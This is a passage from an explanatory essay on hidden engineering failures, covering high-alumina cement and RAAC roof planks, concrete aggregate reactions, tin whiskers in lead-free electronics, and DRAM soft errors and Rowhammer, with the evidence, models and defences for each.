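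The Stepney beams, like the Carola Bridge, were prestressed, and each carried its load alone. The government identified isolated prestressed roof beams as the main hazard and advised engineers to check all of them.

Neville had warned of the danger in 1963. The Institution of Structural Engineers responded by setting up a committee that included him. In 1964 the committee reported that HAC was safe in load-bearing parts if builders took precautions in mixing, placing and curing, and allowed for later heat and humidity. France had banned HAC from public works in 1943, but allowed it again under strict conditions in 1971. West Germany banned it after farm buildings collapsed in 1961, but in those buildings the reinforcing steel had corroded and the cement had a different composition.

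The mechanism had been published, but the safeguard depended on mixing and storage conditions that were hard to maintain. Quon and Malhotra point out that structural concrete usually contains more than 0.45 kilograms of water per kilogram of cement and generally stays above 20 °C, which they expected to cause substantial losses of strength. Kaufman suggested that there might have been no crisis if builders had always followed the conditions in the codes, but that puts too much of the blame on workmanship. A 28-day crushing test also could not show whether the concrete would keep its strength.

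Most HAC buildings stayed up. By May 1975 the authorities had identified about 22,650 of them and found only 350 (1.5 per cent) that needed remedial work, though checks were still under way. Bensted reports no further British collapses by the 1990s. Ordinary safety margins probably explain much of this. The ban on new structural use and the repair of the weakest roofs must also have helped.

Specialists have disagreed about whether to bring HAC back. *High Aluminia Cement Concrete* (1980), a review in The Structural Engineer, concluded there was no case for using it again in prestressed parts. In 1997 a Concrete Society working party, with Bensted as its secretary, encouraged engineers to consider HAC where it had technical advantages. Since 1999 the building regulations have allowed it if the designer can estimate its final strength and show that this is adequate. Older HAC beams remain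 in use, and in its *Managing older buildings guidance* the government tells schools with precast beams from the 1950s to the early 1970s to seek advice on whether the beams contain HAC.

### Lightweight planks and their hidden ends

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is weaker than ordinary concrete from the start. Factories used chemicals to fill a mix of fine material with gas bubbles, poured it around a steel mesh and hardened it in an autoclave, a pressurised steam oven. The planks were light and easy to install. British builders used them in flat roofs, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s.

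Ordinary concrete grips its steel bars tightly and helps protect them from rust. RAAC grips steel poorly, so the planks need crossbars to anchor the long bars, and manufacturers relied on a coating of bitumen or cement latex to prevent corrosion. *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (2019), an alert from Britain's Standing Committee on Structural Safety (SCOSS), describes how both measures fail.

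Water that leaks through the roof can rust the steel, and the rust expands and cracks the concrete. In some wall panels the steel had corroded even where its coating looked intact. The planks also sag over time under their own weight, and in some the middle had dropped by about a hundredth of the span, or 5 centimetres on a 5-metre plank. Rain then collects in the hollow and adds weight, and the sagging can damage the waterproof layer and let in more water.

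The ends of a plank can fail with much less warning. Near a support, the load pushes the middle of the plank down past its end, which engineers call shear. If the long bars stop short of the support, only weak concrete resists the shear there. Failure is more likely if the bearing, the strip on which the plank rests, is narrow. SCOSS treats a bearing under 40 millimetres as a warning sign. Builders sometimes cut planks to length, which could remove the closely spaced crossbars near the end. LABC's *SCOSS* (2020) describes a school roof that collapsed in 2017 after alterations to the building had left a plank with too little bearing.

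On a weekend in July 2018, part of the roof of Singlewell Primary School in Kent collapsed while nobody was inside. SCOSS reports shear cracks beside a support and possible signs that the reinforcing steel did not reach the support. Extra load from recent resurfacing or the hot weather may have contributed.

Engineers had known about problems with RAAC for decades. Many roof planks failed in the 1980s, and owners demolished a large proportion of such roofs. BRE reported sagging, cracks and early corrosion in 1996. SCOSS recommended inspections in 1999, but its view at the time, quoted in Tes' *RAAC timeline*, was that deterioration in general "does not jeopardise structural safety". *Identifying problematic RAAC planks* (Rushton, 2019) explains that surveyors had regarded sagging and cracks across the plank as the main warning signs. Those signs show that a plank is bending too far, but a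 plank with a weak end may look sound until it falls.

### From the 2019 alert to the school closures

In a May 2019 alert, SCOSS put the useful life of RAAC planks from before 1980 at about 30 years and recommended that owners consider replacing them all. The Department for Education instead let schools keep using rooms with RAAC unless surveyors graded it "critical". In the summer of 2023, panels failed in two schools and a commercial building, and the department judged that a visual inspection would have rated them non-critical. One plank stayed wedged in place, so the department's experts could examine it for two days. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026) dates that plank's failure to July 2018 in one passage, apparently by mistake.

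On 31 August 2023, days before the new term, the Department for Education told schools and colleges to vacate every space with confirmed reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) unless safety measures were in place. Term started late in 19 cases, and four cases involved fully remote teaching. Professor Chris Goodier of Loughborough University told the committee that very little was known at the time about RAAC as a structural material, compared with ordinary concrete.

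The Department for Education's *Education Secretary sets timeline for RAAC removal in schools*, from October 2025, counts 237 affected schools and colleges in England, out of more than 22,000. The department planned to rebuild 123 and fund smaller removal projects at 108, with other arrangements for six. By February 2026, 71 were free of RAAC, according to the government's reply to the House of Commons Education Committee. The government has promised that by 2029 every affected school will either be free of RAAC or have its rebuild "in delivery", a phrase that can cover projects on which building has not begun. Dyson's *In delivery?*, from October 2026, found 100 schools with RAAC still waiting for work on their rebuilds to start.

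RAAC is also present in hospitals and other buildings, and in 2019 there was no central register of it. The number of recorded collapses is very small compared with the number of affected schools alone, which supports the view that most planks had enough spare strength. But the low number of collapses did not justify keeping a particular room open, because surveyors could not reliably identify the planks about to fail.

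### Damage from the stone in the concrete

Sand and stone make up most of ordinary concrete, and some kinds react after the concrete sets. In 1940 Thomas Stanton, an engineer with California's highway department, explained cracks that had puzzled engineers there. Alkalis in the cement (sodium and potassium compounds) make the water in the concrete's pores strongly alkaline. This water reacts with certain forms of silica in the stone to produce a gel, which absorbs more water, swells and cracks the concrete. Engineers call this the alkali–silica reaction.

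Stanton showed that the damage came from combining a reactive sand with a high-alkali cement. Either material could perform well without the other, so testing each for strength or purity would not have revealed the danger. Engineers now choose less reactive stone, limit the alkalis or replace some of the cement with materials such as fly ash, a residue from coal burning. The reaction usually takes years to produce visible cracks, and many affected dams and bridges remain in service.

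Pyrrhotite, an iron sulphide mineral, oxidises when air and moisture reach it inside concrete, and releases sulphuric acid. The sulphate then reacts with the cement to form minerals that take up more room and crack the concrete. Thousands of houses in north-eastern Connecticut have crumbling foundations because a local quarry supplied stone containing pyrrhotite from the 1980s onwards. Cracks often appeared only after 10 to 20 years, and the lasting repair is to lift the house and replace the foundation. Houses around Trois-Rivières in Quebec suffered similar damage, often within a few years. A European standard of 2002 set a much stricter sulphur limit for stone known to contain pyrrhotite, but American builders had no equivalent rule when most of the Connecticut houses were built.

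### What accelerated ageing can establish

Laboratories try to compress decades into weeks by heating samples. If one reaction with activation energy E causes the damage, raising the absolute temperature from T₁ to T₂ speeds it up by a factor of

exp[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where R is the gas constant. This is the same exponential that governs the release of Wigner energy from graphite.

Quon and Malhotra's results show how uncertain the extrapolation can be. In dry storage, one day at 66 °C produced about as much conversion, roughly two-thirds, as 179 days at 30 °C. That implies an activation energy of roughly 120 kilojoules per mole, and the formula predicts the same conversion after about four years at 18 °C. But in Teychenné's tests at 18 °C, conversion rarely exceeded 60 per cent even after eight and a half years. The concretes and storage conditions differed, so the comparison is rough,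 but the predicted time was too short by at least a factor of two.

An accelerated test is more reliable when engineers use it only to measure an end point. A designer who knows the strength of fully converted HAC concrete can use that figure without knowing how long conversion will take. Bensted says that engineers can easily predict this strength by keeping samples in hot water, and gives five days at 38 °C as an example from the current European standard. Five days seems short compared with Quon and Malhotra's results, in which cylinders at 38 °C were generally less than 20 per cent converted after a week and weakest at 28 days. Those cylinders had first spent a day at 18 °C, which let the unstable crystals form and may explain part of the difference.

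Heat can also change which crystals form initially. In *Enhanced Properties of Alumina Cement Adhesive for Large-Tonnage Insulator*, alumina cement formed CAH₁₀ at 20 °C, a different unstable crystal at 50 °C and only the stable products at 70 °C. Bensted adds that conversion before the concrete hardens can make a low-water mix less porous. A sample that was hot from the start may therefore be stronger than a beam that hardened cool and converted years later.

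Heating can change which of two competing reactions runs faster. Suppose one reaction has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, another has 100, and the first runs ten times as fast as the second at 20 °C. Heating to 80 °C makes the first 33 times faster and the second about 1,070 times faster, so the second runs about three times as fast as the first. A test at 80 °C would then mainly measure damage from the second reaction, which matters little at 20 °C. A common quick test for the alkali–silica reaction keeps mortar bars in sodium hydroxide solution at 80 °C for two weeks. It rejects some stone with a good service record and passes some that later causes damage, so engineers often also use a test that keeps concrete at 38 °C for a year or more.

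The RAAC failures in schools depended on leaking roofs, added surfacing, cut ends and narrow bearings, so heating a sound plank would not have reproduced them. SCOSS advised engineers to work out how a roof could collapse before assuming that it would give adequate warning.

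## Tin whiskers after the move to lead-free electronics

Manufacturers coat the terminals, connectors and metal cases of electronic parts with tin because it resists corrosion and takes solder well. However, pure tin can slowly grow whiskers, hair-like metal crystals that conduct electricity and can short-circuit a device. A few per cent of lead in the coating largely prevents this, but European rules removed lead from most new electronics starting on 1 July 2006.

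### How a whisker causes a fault

*How the Risk of Tin Whiskers Affects Design Decisions* (Pecht, Osterman and colleagues, 2025) reports that whiskers are typically 1 to 3 micrometres thick, a small fraction of the width of a human hair. Most are under a millimetre long, though some exceed 10 millimetres. They grow from the base and don't need moisture or an applied voltage.

A whisker that touches a neighbouring conductor opens a new path for current. Its resistance is

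R = 4ρL / (πd²)

where L is its length, d its thickness and ρ the resistivity of tin, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-metres. A whisker 2 millimetres long and 1 micrometre thick has a resistance of about 280 ohms. In air it takes roughly 5 milliamps to melt a whisker of this size, so a sensor circuit that sends 1 milliamp through it leaves the short in place. A larger current melts the whisker. The fault then lasts only a moment, and investigators may find nothing.

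If the power supply is powerful enough, the whisker vaporises and starts an arc that can carry hundreds of amps, according to NASA's *Basic Information Regarding Tin Whiskers*. Air tends to quench the arc, so it starts more easily in a vacuum, where 4 volts can be enough. Barr (2007), in *Mitigating and Preventing the Growth of Tin and Other Metal Whiskers*, describes a 28-volt test in nitrogen at normal pressure. The arc carried about 17 amps for nearly half a second before it blew a 10-amp fuse. Melted tin then reconnected the contacts and carried about 70 amps until the power went off. The experimenters used a tin wire about ten times thicker than a typical whisker, but Barr reports that real whiskers gave much the same result.

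NASA's *History of Tin Whiskers* dates the first report of these arcs to 1992, 46 years after engineers had reported whiskers on electronic hardware.

### Why growth is hard to predict

The leading explanation is that whiskers relieve compressive stress in the coating. Where tin covers copper, copper atoms diffuse into the tin and form the compound Cu₆Sn₅, which squeezes the tin around it. Tin atoms move away from the pressure and join the base of a crystal at the surface, pushing it outwards. The plating process, a tightened screw, a bend or a scratch can also stress the coating. In a rival theory, whiskers result from changes in the tin's grain structure that may not depend on stress, and NASA says specialists have not agreed on a single explanation.

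Even if the stress theory is correct, engineers would need to know the stress and grain structure throughout a part's coating to predict whisker growth on it. Experiments have given conflicting results even on simpler questions. Some found that whiskers grew fastest near 50 °C and others at room temperature, and researchers disagree about whether humidity matters. The first whisker may appear after days or years, and reported growth rates range from 0.03 to 9 millimetres a year.

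Lengths also vary widely within one set of specimens. In an example from NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), the median whisker was about 150 micrometres long, but 0.5 per cent were as long as 2 millimetres. The logarithms of the lengths roughly followed a normal distribution, so the share of whiskers longer than a gap of g micrometres is

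P = 1 − Φ(ln(g/150) / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the two figures imply that s is about 1. Then 3 per cent of the whiskers are long enough to cross a gap of 1 millimetre, 11 per cent a gap of half a millimetre, and 30 per cent a gap of a quarter of a millimetre. A whisker must also grow in the right direction to cause a short, but the same coating is still more dangerous when parts are packed more closely.

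The main industry test for whiskers, JESD201, exposes samples to heat, humidity and temperature cycles. Pecht and colleagues describe tests by the capacitor maker Murata that used three samples per condition and ran for up to 4,000 hours (five and a half months). Nobody has established how many years of service such a test represents. SMTnet shows a sample on which whiskers grew from 10 to 20 micrometres to more than 150 during two and a half to five years in storage. Whiskers are also difficult to measure. When Hewlett-Packard had trained inspectors examine identical hardware, the standard deviation of their length readings was 18 to 26 micrometres, and the limit for rejecting a part was 40 micrometres.

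### The protection that lead provided

The earliest recorded whisker failures involved cadmium. Leidecker and Brusse (2006), in *Tin Whiskers*, list cadmium whiskers on capacitors in military equipment in 1946 and in telephone equipment in 1948. Reports of zinc whiskers followed in 1954 and of tin whiskers by 1959. Researchers at Bell Labs later found that adding lead to tin suppressed the growth, for reasons that are still not fully understood. As little as 1 per cent lead reduces the risk, and engineers generally consider 3 per cent enough to eliminate it. Tin-lead coatings can still grow whiskers, but these are usually less than 50 micrometres long.

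Electronics makers used tin-lead solder because it melts at a low temperature and flows well. The lead also gave most of their products protection against whiskers, whether or not the designers had heard of them. Some users chose this protection deliberately. Most military specifications banned pure tin, and the connector maker AMP chose an alloy with 7 per cent lead partly to hold back whiskers. But NASA found that many electronics manufacturers did not know whiskers existed.

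The European Union's Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) rules limit lead because it is toxic to workers and contaminates the environment when people discard old equipment. The rules allow at most 0.1 per cent lead in any uniform material, a tenth of the smallest amount known to reduce whisker risk. Pure tin was a cheap and convenient replacement that soldered well, so an ordinary check of a new coating revealed no problem. Engineers had published the mechanism decades earlier, so the manufacturers who overlooked it failed to use existing knowledge.

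### Failures attributed to whiskers

NASA's *Whisker Failures* collects publicly reported cases. The strength of the evidence varies greatly, as these examples show.

| Case | What happened | Evidence for whiskers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight communications satellites, 1998–2006 | 11 control processors failed, and four satellites were lost | Inferred from a distance; nobody could examine the relays |
| Millstone nuclear plant, US, 2005 | Reactor shut down | Strong: photographs show whiskers between a diode terminal and a circuit trace |
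| Relays in military aircraft, reported in 2002 | Arcs burned through the metal cases | Good: a similar relay had whiskers |
| 48-volt power supply, reported in 2002 | Circuit breaker tripped | Moderate: the parts had whiskers, but engineers assumed the short |
| Heart pacemakers, 1986 | Recall after short circuits | Good: the US medical regulator issued guidance on whiskers |

The satellites all shared one Hughes design, with a main control processor and a spare. After three processors failed in mid-1998, Hughes engineers and outside experts confirmed that short circuits had blown fuses in the processors. They called tin-plated relays the "most likely cause". More failures in the same design strengthened that explanation, but NASA still lists whiskers as the suspected cause. One of the lost satellites, Galaxy IV, had already lost its other processor for an unrelated reason.

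RoHS did not cause these failures. The satellites went into orbit between 1992 and 1995, and the last processor on the list failed in January 2006. Some manufacturers had been using pure tin for years, occasionally even when the specification prohibited it, as the supplier of the aircraft relays did.

### The Toyota pedal

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics. After complaints that Toyotas had sped up by themselves, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

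One driver had kept a faulty pedal from a 2002 car. NASA found a whisker 1.9 millimetres long inside it, connecting the outputs of the pedal's two position sensors with a resistance of 248 ohms. A second whisker, at least 1.5 millimetres long, was growing from a 5-volt terminal beside one of the outputs but had not reached anything. Two other pedals contained whiskers.

The engine computer compares the two sensors to detect a fault in either. NASA reproduced the short in a 2005 Camry. If it occurred during driving, the computer lit a warning lamp and limited the throttle. After a restart, pressing the pedal slowly gave a jumpy response and could open the throttle fully. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, and the brakes worked. Toyota's *‘Tin Whiskers’ and Other Discredited Unintended Acceleration Theories* says that the company's systems detect such a short and limit the throttle.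 That is incomplete, because NASA found that the limit could fail after a restart.

The car would accelerate strongly with nobody pressing the pedal only if a second fault occurred in the right place, with the right resistance and at the right time. Second faults that didn't meet all these conditions should be much more common and should leave fault codes in the computer, but warranty records showed no unusual number of such codes. NASA found no proof that the electronics had caused large throttle openings, but added that this did not show it was impossible.

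NHTSA rejected the electronic explanation. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) summarises the joint study's conclusion that drivers pressing the wrong pedal most likely caused the low-speed surges. In 2012 NHTSA's head, David Strickland, wrote that the agency knew of no unintended acceleration crash in which anyone had identified a whisker short as a cause.

Sood, Osterman and Pecht (2011), in *Tin Whisker Analysis of Toyota's Electronic Throttle Controls*, also reported whiskers in a pedal. *CALCE Prediction of Potential Failures Risks in Toyota Vehicles Confirmed by NASA*, from the campaign group Center for Auto Safety, cites their estimate of a 140 in a million chance of a whisker short. If a second short were equally likely and independent, both would occur in about 1 pedal in 50 million. But the shorts are not independent, because a coating that grows one long whisker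 may well grow another, as the faulty pedal's did. The true risk could therefore be much higher, though the shortage of fault codes is good evidence that whiskers did not cause many of the reported accelerations.

### Exemptions and substitutes for lead

RoHS exempts implanted medical devices such as pacemakers. Barr explained in 2007 that defence and aerospace equipment fell outside the categories the rules covered, although it was not explicitly exempted. The rules also allowed exemptions where replacing lead was impracticable or likely to do more harm than good.

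Even with a legal exemption, companies may not be able to get leaded parts. Pecht and colleagues estimate that less than 2 per cent of components now have lead-based plating. Military and space companies can dip a lead-free part in molten tin-lead solder, but the heat and handling may damage it, and any spot the solder misses can still grow whiskers.

Manufacturers have other ways to reduce the risk. A layer of nickel under the tin reduces stress in the coating, as does baking the part at 150 °C for an hour. Some makers use matte tin, which lacks the brightening chemicals associated with whiskers, or add silver to the tin. Assemblers can also cover a finished circuit board with plastic. NASA had good results with a urethane coating 50 to 75 micrometres thick, but Barr reports that no coating prevents whiskers entirely and that one coating seemed to make them start sooner.

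The US aerospace industry's standard sets several levels of control over lead-free materials, from none to a ban on lead-free finishes. Spacecraft and missile programmes mostly choose the ban or the next strictest level. Pecht and colleagues consider the standard far too cautious and argue that tested commercial parts, with extra protection where necessary, can be more reliable than re-coated parts.

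### Forecasts and the record since 2006

CALCE, Pecht's own research centre at the University of Maryland, was once much more pessimistic. An undated warning on its *Tin Whiskers* page says that without decisive action "serious consequences are inevitable". In January 2005, NASA's *Tin Whisker (and Other Metal Whisker) Homepage* listed a Fortune magazine article titled "Tin Whiskers: The Next Y2K Problem?"

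Whiskers did not go on to cause widespread failures. Pecht and colleagues put the risk of a whisker failure in a typical personal computer's motherboard at less than 0.03 per cent, and they expect connectors to wear out or solder to crack first. Murata says it has shipped more than two trillion parts with a tin-silver-copper finish without a whisker failure. Murata is describing its own products, though, and some failures may have gone undetected because customers rarely examine a failed phone under a microscope. Even so, companies would have noticed the returns if whiskers had ruined a large share of consumer electronics.

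NASA's failure list, updated in April 2026, contains no dated event after 2006. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list is a sample and omits even the Toyota pedal case. Leidecker and Brusse believed that the public record covered a small fraction of cases, partly because companies often refused permission to publish.

The warning was also about what would happen if manufacturers simply switched to pure tin. They added nickel layers, changed their plating and tested for whiskers, so the good record doesn't show what would have happened without these precautions. The precautions and the short lives of most consumer products probably both helped prevent failures.

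A risk that is negligible for one computer can matter in a large system. If each of 1,000 boards had a 0.03 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 26 per cent. Consumer products typically last three to seven years, much less than many satellites and weapons. Pecht and colleagues point out that cars and gas-industry equipment, with expected lives of 10 to 20 years, use pure tin without much apparent concern about whiskers. This is useful evidence about long service on the ground but weak evidence about spacecraft, where a whisker can start an arc more easily and nobody can replace the part.

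## Memory errors that appeared as chips became denser

A memory chip can return wrong data even when nothing in it is broken. Engineers call this a soft error. A stored bit flips between 0 and 1, and the cell works normally again once the computer writes new data to it. In the 1970s, radiation from the chips' own packaging flipped bits at random. From about 2010, manufacturers sold chips with a different weakness, called Rowhammer, where repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in the rows beside it.

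### How a memory cell stores a bit

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each cell has a capacitor, which holds electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. In many cells a charged capacitor means 1 and an empty one means 0. The cells form a grid. To open a row, the chip raises the voltage on the wordline, a wire that runs along the row. This turns on the row's switches, and the charge flows down the columns to amplifiers, which read the stored values and write them back.

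Charge also leaks away by itself, so the computer has to refresh every row by opening it regularly, traditionally at least once every 64 milliseconds. In simplified form, a cell keeps its bit until the next refresh if

Lt + Nδ < Q_crit

L is the leakage rate, and t is the time since the last refresh. N is the number of disturbances in that time, and δ is the charge each one adds or removes. Q_crit, the critical charge, is the smallest change in charge that flips the bit. A single particle of radiation can deliver more than Q_crit. In Rowhammer, δ is tiny, but N can exceed 100,000.

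*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons why cells in denser memory are more likely to disturb each other. Smaller cells hold less charge, which lowers Q_crit. Cells and wires that are closer together interfere with each other more, which raises δ. Manufacturing becomes less uniform at small sizes, so more cells are exceptionally weak.

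### Alpha particles from the packaging

In 1974 Intel introduced the 2107, a DRAM chip with about 4,000 bits, which later showed random errors. In 1978 Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel showed that alpha particles caused the errors. These fast helium nuclei came from traces of radioactive uranium and thorium in the ceramic lid of the chip's package.

The charges involved make the explanation plausible. May (1992), in *Alpha Particles and One Time Pads*, recalls that by 1976 the difference between a 1 and a 0 was less than half a million electrons, or 80 femtocoulombs (fC). Rauch, in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, gives the charge that radiation frees in silicon as about 44 fC for each million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. For a typical alpha particle of 5 MeV, that is

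5 × 44 = 220 fC, or about 1.4 million electrons

Some of this charge recombines or drifts away, but a cell had to collect only a little over a third of it to flip. Alpha particles also stop within 20 to 50 micrometres, so they release their charge close to the cells, whereas beta particles and gamma rays spread theirs over millimetres or centimetres.

May and Woods also gathered direct evidence by exposing chips to a polonium source, which emits alpha particles, and analysing the ceramic. They measured how the effect changed with cell size and simulated the error rate. According to Rauch, the lids gave off 200 to 700 alpha particles per square centimetre every 1,000 hours, roughly ten times the usual specification for ceramic. Each chip had a 1 to 3 per cent chance of an error in those 1,000 hours. A computer with 1,000 of these chips, half a megabyte in all, would therefore have had an error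 every 33 to 100 hours on average.

The ceramic was contaminated because the supplier's plant in Colorado was using water polluted by waste from a uranium mine upstream. IBM later had a similar problem with a batch of memory chips and traced it to polonium in nitric acid. The acid's supplier had blown dust out of its bottles with a faulty device that contained polonium.

Physicists already knew how alpha particles affected radiation detectors, and in 1975 engineers at Hughes Aircraft had blamed cosmic rays for errors in satellite electronics. But May says nobody before 1977 knew that alpha particles from packaging could flip memory bits.

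Cosmic rays cause memory errors on the ground as well. James Ziegler of IBM and William Lanford of Yale predicted this in 1979, but the first experimental evidence appeared only in 1994. IBM compared the same type of chip at different altitudes and underground, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. The chips had polonium contamination from the nitric acid problem, which complicated the results.

Manufacturers reduced alpha errors with purer materials, and changes in cell design made DRAM much less sensitive to cosmic rays. Ziegler reports in *Trends in Electronic Reliability* that the cosmic-ray error rate per bit fell about a millionfold in 15 years. By his estimate, 32 megabytes of memory built from chips of about 1985 would have had an error every eight hours, while the same amount built from much denser later chips might go a century without one. Particles hit smaller cells less often,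 and many new designs insulated the stored charge from the silicon below, where particles release much of their charge. Rauch adds that manufacturers kept the critical charge from shrinking along with the cells. Greater density therefore made DRAM more resistant to radiation in the long run, but it also brought rows close enough to disturb each other.

### The discovery of Rowhammer

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules (small circuit boards that carry memory chips) from three major manufacturers, with 972 chips in total. They kept the modules at 50 °C and connected them to programmable boards that controlled the timing of every access. They filled each module with known data, opened and closed each row every 55 nanoseconds, and then looked for changed bits. At that rate, a row opens more than a million times between refreshes.

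Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. The most sensitive of three modules studied closely had its first error after 139,000 openings. That many openings take less than 8 milliseconds, an eighth of the time between refreshes. If a cell could lose, say, 70,000 electrons before its bit flipped, each opening would need to remove only half an electron on average.

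Both reading and writing caused errors if the row opened and closed each time, but many reads from a row that opened only once caused none. Kim and colleagues concluded that repeatedly switching the wordline caused the errors. They suggested three ways it could drain nearby cells: electrical interference that briefly half-opens their switches, tiny unintended connections between components, and energetic electrons that enter neighbouring rows. They could not examine the chips' internal structure to decide between these. Mutlu and Kim report in *RowHammer* that at least two major manufacturers later confirmed all three as possible causes.

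The errors are fairly clearly linked to new manufacturing processes. The oldest modules from each company had no errors, and the first vulnerable ones generally appeared with a new version of the chip. Error counts then jumped and gradually fell. Kim and colleagues think this may be because companies adopted a new process and slowly improved it. The newest modules from one manufacturer had almost no errors.

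Manufacturers had known since Intel's 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, that cells could disturb each other. They designed circuits to isolate cells and tested finished chips for the problem, but vulnerable chips still reached customers. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), an article for Intel, says that the company observed Rowhammer failures in 2012, before the 2014 study. Intel filed several patent applications that year, and the earliest became public while the study was under review.

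### How the threshold fell

The number of openings needed to flip a bit has fallen since then. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which chips made between 2018 and 2020 failed after about a tenth as many openings as chips from 2012 and 2013. Luo, Yüksel and colleagues measured thresholds in 12 types of chip in *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025), and the table shows seven of them.

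| Chip | Date on chip | Average openings before first error |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung 8 Gb, version B | 2016 | 43,840 |
| Samsung 8 Gb, version D | 2021 | 15,398 |
| Samsung 8 Gb, version E | 2023 | 9,684 |
| Samsung 16 Gb, version M | 2021 | 16,732 |
| Samsung 16 Gb, version B | 2023 | 26,415 |
| Samsung 16 Gb, version C | 2024 | 11,355 |
| Micron 8 Gb, version E | 2024 | 44,468 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 139,000 of 2014. The 2014 figure was the lowest count for any row tested in one module, with one neighbouring row in use. The newer figures are averages over many rows, with the rows on both sides in use, and they count each side's openings separately. Within the table, the threshold of Samsung's 8-gigabit chips fell by a factor of 4.5 in seven years, but the Micron chip shows that newer chips are not always weaker.

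Researchers also found that a row can disturb its neighbours by staying open for a long time. This effect, called RowPress, can require orders of magnitude fewer openings than Rowhammer. In the 2014 comparison, many reads during one opening had caused no errors, but that did not rule out an effect from how long the row stayed open.

### Models that disagree with real chips

Several groups have tried to explain these effects by simulating how electrons move inside cells. Luo and colleagues compared the simulations with tests of 96 real chips. The leading model of Rowhammer predicts that bits can change only from 1 to 0 when the rows on both sides of a cell are in use. In the tests, every type of chip had errors in both directions. Changes from 0 to 1 appeared first, after about 25 per cent fewer openings on average, but by 500,000 openings changes from 1 to 0 were about twice as common.

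RowPress showed the opposite mismatch. With one neighbouring row in use, the models predicted errors in both directions, but almost all the measured errors were from 1 to 0.

Luo and colleagues suggest that either the models omit an important mechanism or researchers are wrong about how the chips store data. Some cells store a 1 as an empty capacitor. Manufacturers don't publish which ones, so researchers infer it from how cells lose data when they aren't refreshed. If they had mislabelled a whole row, every change in it would appear reversed. That can't explain the Rowhammer results, because the same row had errors in both directions. Mislabelling could explain them only if the row contained both kinds of cell, as some Micron chips do. More than ten years after the 2014 study, researchers still can't fully explain these errors, though they can produce them reliably.

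### Why defences kept failing

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence based on chance. Whenever a row opens and closes, the computer sometimes refreshes a neighbour too. If the neighbour has a probability p of a refresh each time, the chance that it gets none during N openings is

(1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 139,000, this chance is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. If the threshold falls to 10,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 22,000, which is far too high when a program can try thousands of times a second. A larger p restores the protection, but the extra refreshes take time and energy. The method works without recognising a suspicious pattern of use, but choosing a safe p requires knowing the threshold.

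Manufacturers instead equipped their chips with target row refresh, circuits that check for dangerous patterns of use and refresh the rows at risk. Cojocar and Leong describe how researchers got past this defence with patterns that it did not handle. Outsiders also find it hard to check a protection hidden inside a chip. Defences in the processor rely on information about which rows are neighbours, but chips rearrange their row addresses internally and replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere.

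Error-correcting codes store extra bits so that a computer can detect and repair mistakes. They were designed for random faults, such as those from radiation. A common code corrects one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, but it can miss three or more. In one of the worst modules from 2014, the cells that Rowhammer could flip were scattered without any obvious pattern, but there were so many that about 184,000 words contained at least two. A cell that has flipped once is also very likely to flip again under the same treatment, whereas radiation can strike any cell.

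Attackers can use these errors because they are repeatable. In 2015 Google's Project Zero security team showed that an ordinary program could exploit Rowhammer to take control of a computer, and other researchers have since demonstrated many more attacks. Mutlu and Kim call Rowhammer perhaps the first circuit-level fault to become a practical and widespread security problem. Of these engineering cases, it is the closest to deliberate attacks on AI systems, because people can search for new ways to cause it, whereas errors from radiation happen by chance.

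A search of this kind is hard to defend against with a fixed threshold, because the number of row openings needed to flip a bit depends on the access pattern. Engineers can measure that number only for the patterns they test, and they set the defence to act before the lowest value they find. If an untested pattern needs fewer openings, the defence acts too late. Ordinary software may never use that pattern, but an attacker has a reason to look for it.

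In *ScaleDisturb*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern by varying how long nearby rows stay open. In tests on 196 chips of the widely used DDR4 type, the pattern lowered the smallest threshold in a module by an average of 16 per cent, and by up to 52 per cent, compared with the equivalent RowPress pattern. On a computer whose memory had built-in protection, it also caused errors in some conditions where the RowPress pattern caused none.

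### Thresholds that change, and errors further away

Even a complete list of patterns would not give a fixed threshold. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured the same rows repeatedly and found that their thresholds changed unpredictably. The highest value for one row was 3.5 times its lowest. In one case the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements. Repeating the test that many times takes about 9.5 seconds for one row with a threshold of 1,000, and about 29 days for all the rows in one section of a chip.

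Engineers can allow for this with a safety factor, by setting the defence to act well below the lowest threshold they have measured, but larger margins slow the computer much more. For one defence, Olgun and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent margin slows the computer by 5.9 per cent and a 50 per cent margin by 45 per cent.

Manufacturers do not disclose their chips' thresholds, so computer designers have to measure them. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 212 chips, examined what happens if designers measure every row once and use the lowest result for the whole chip. Up to 12 rows in a chip could still fail. A margin of 21 per cent prevented every error seen in 1,000 repeated measurements, but further measurements could still find a lower threshold.

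The paper therefore recommends designing computers to tolerate some errors. Its model predicts that, without a margin, a simple error-correcting code could leave an uncorrectable error as often as about every 20 months. Checking the memory about every 65 hours, and giving a large margin to any row that has had an error, would extend this worst-case interval to about 2,100 years. These figures depend on a model fitted to the chips tested, so they are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the life of a particular computer.

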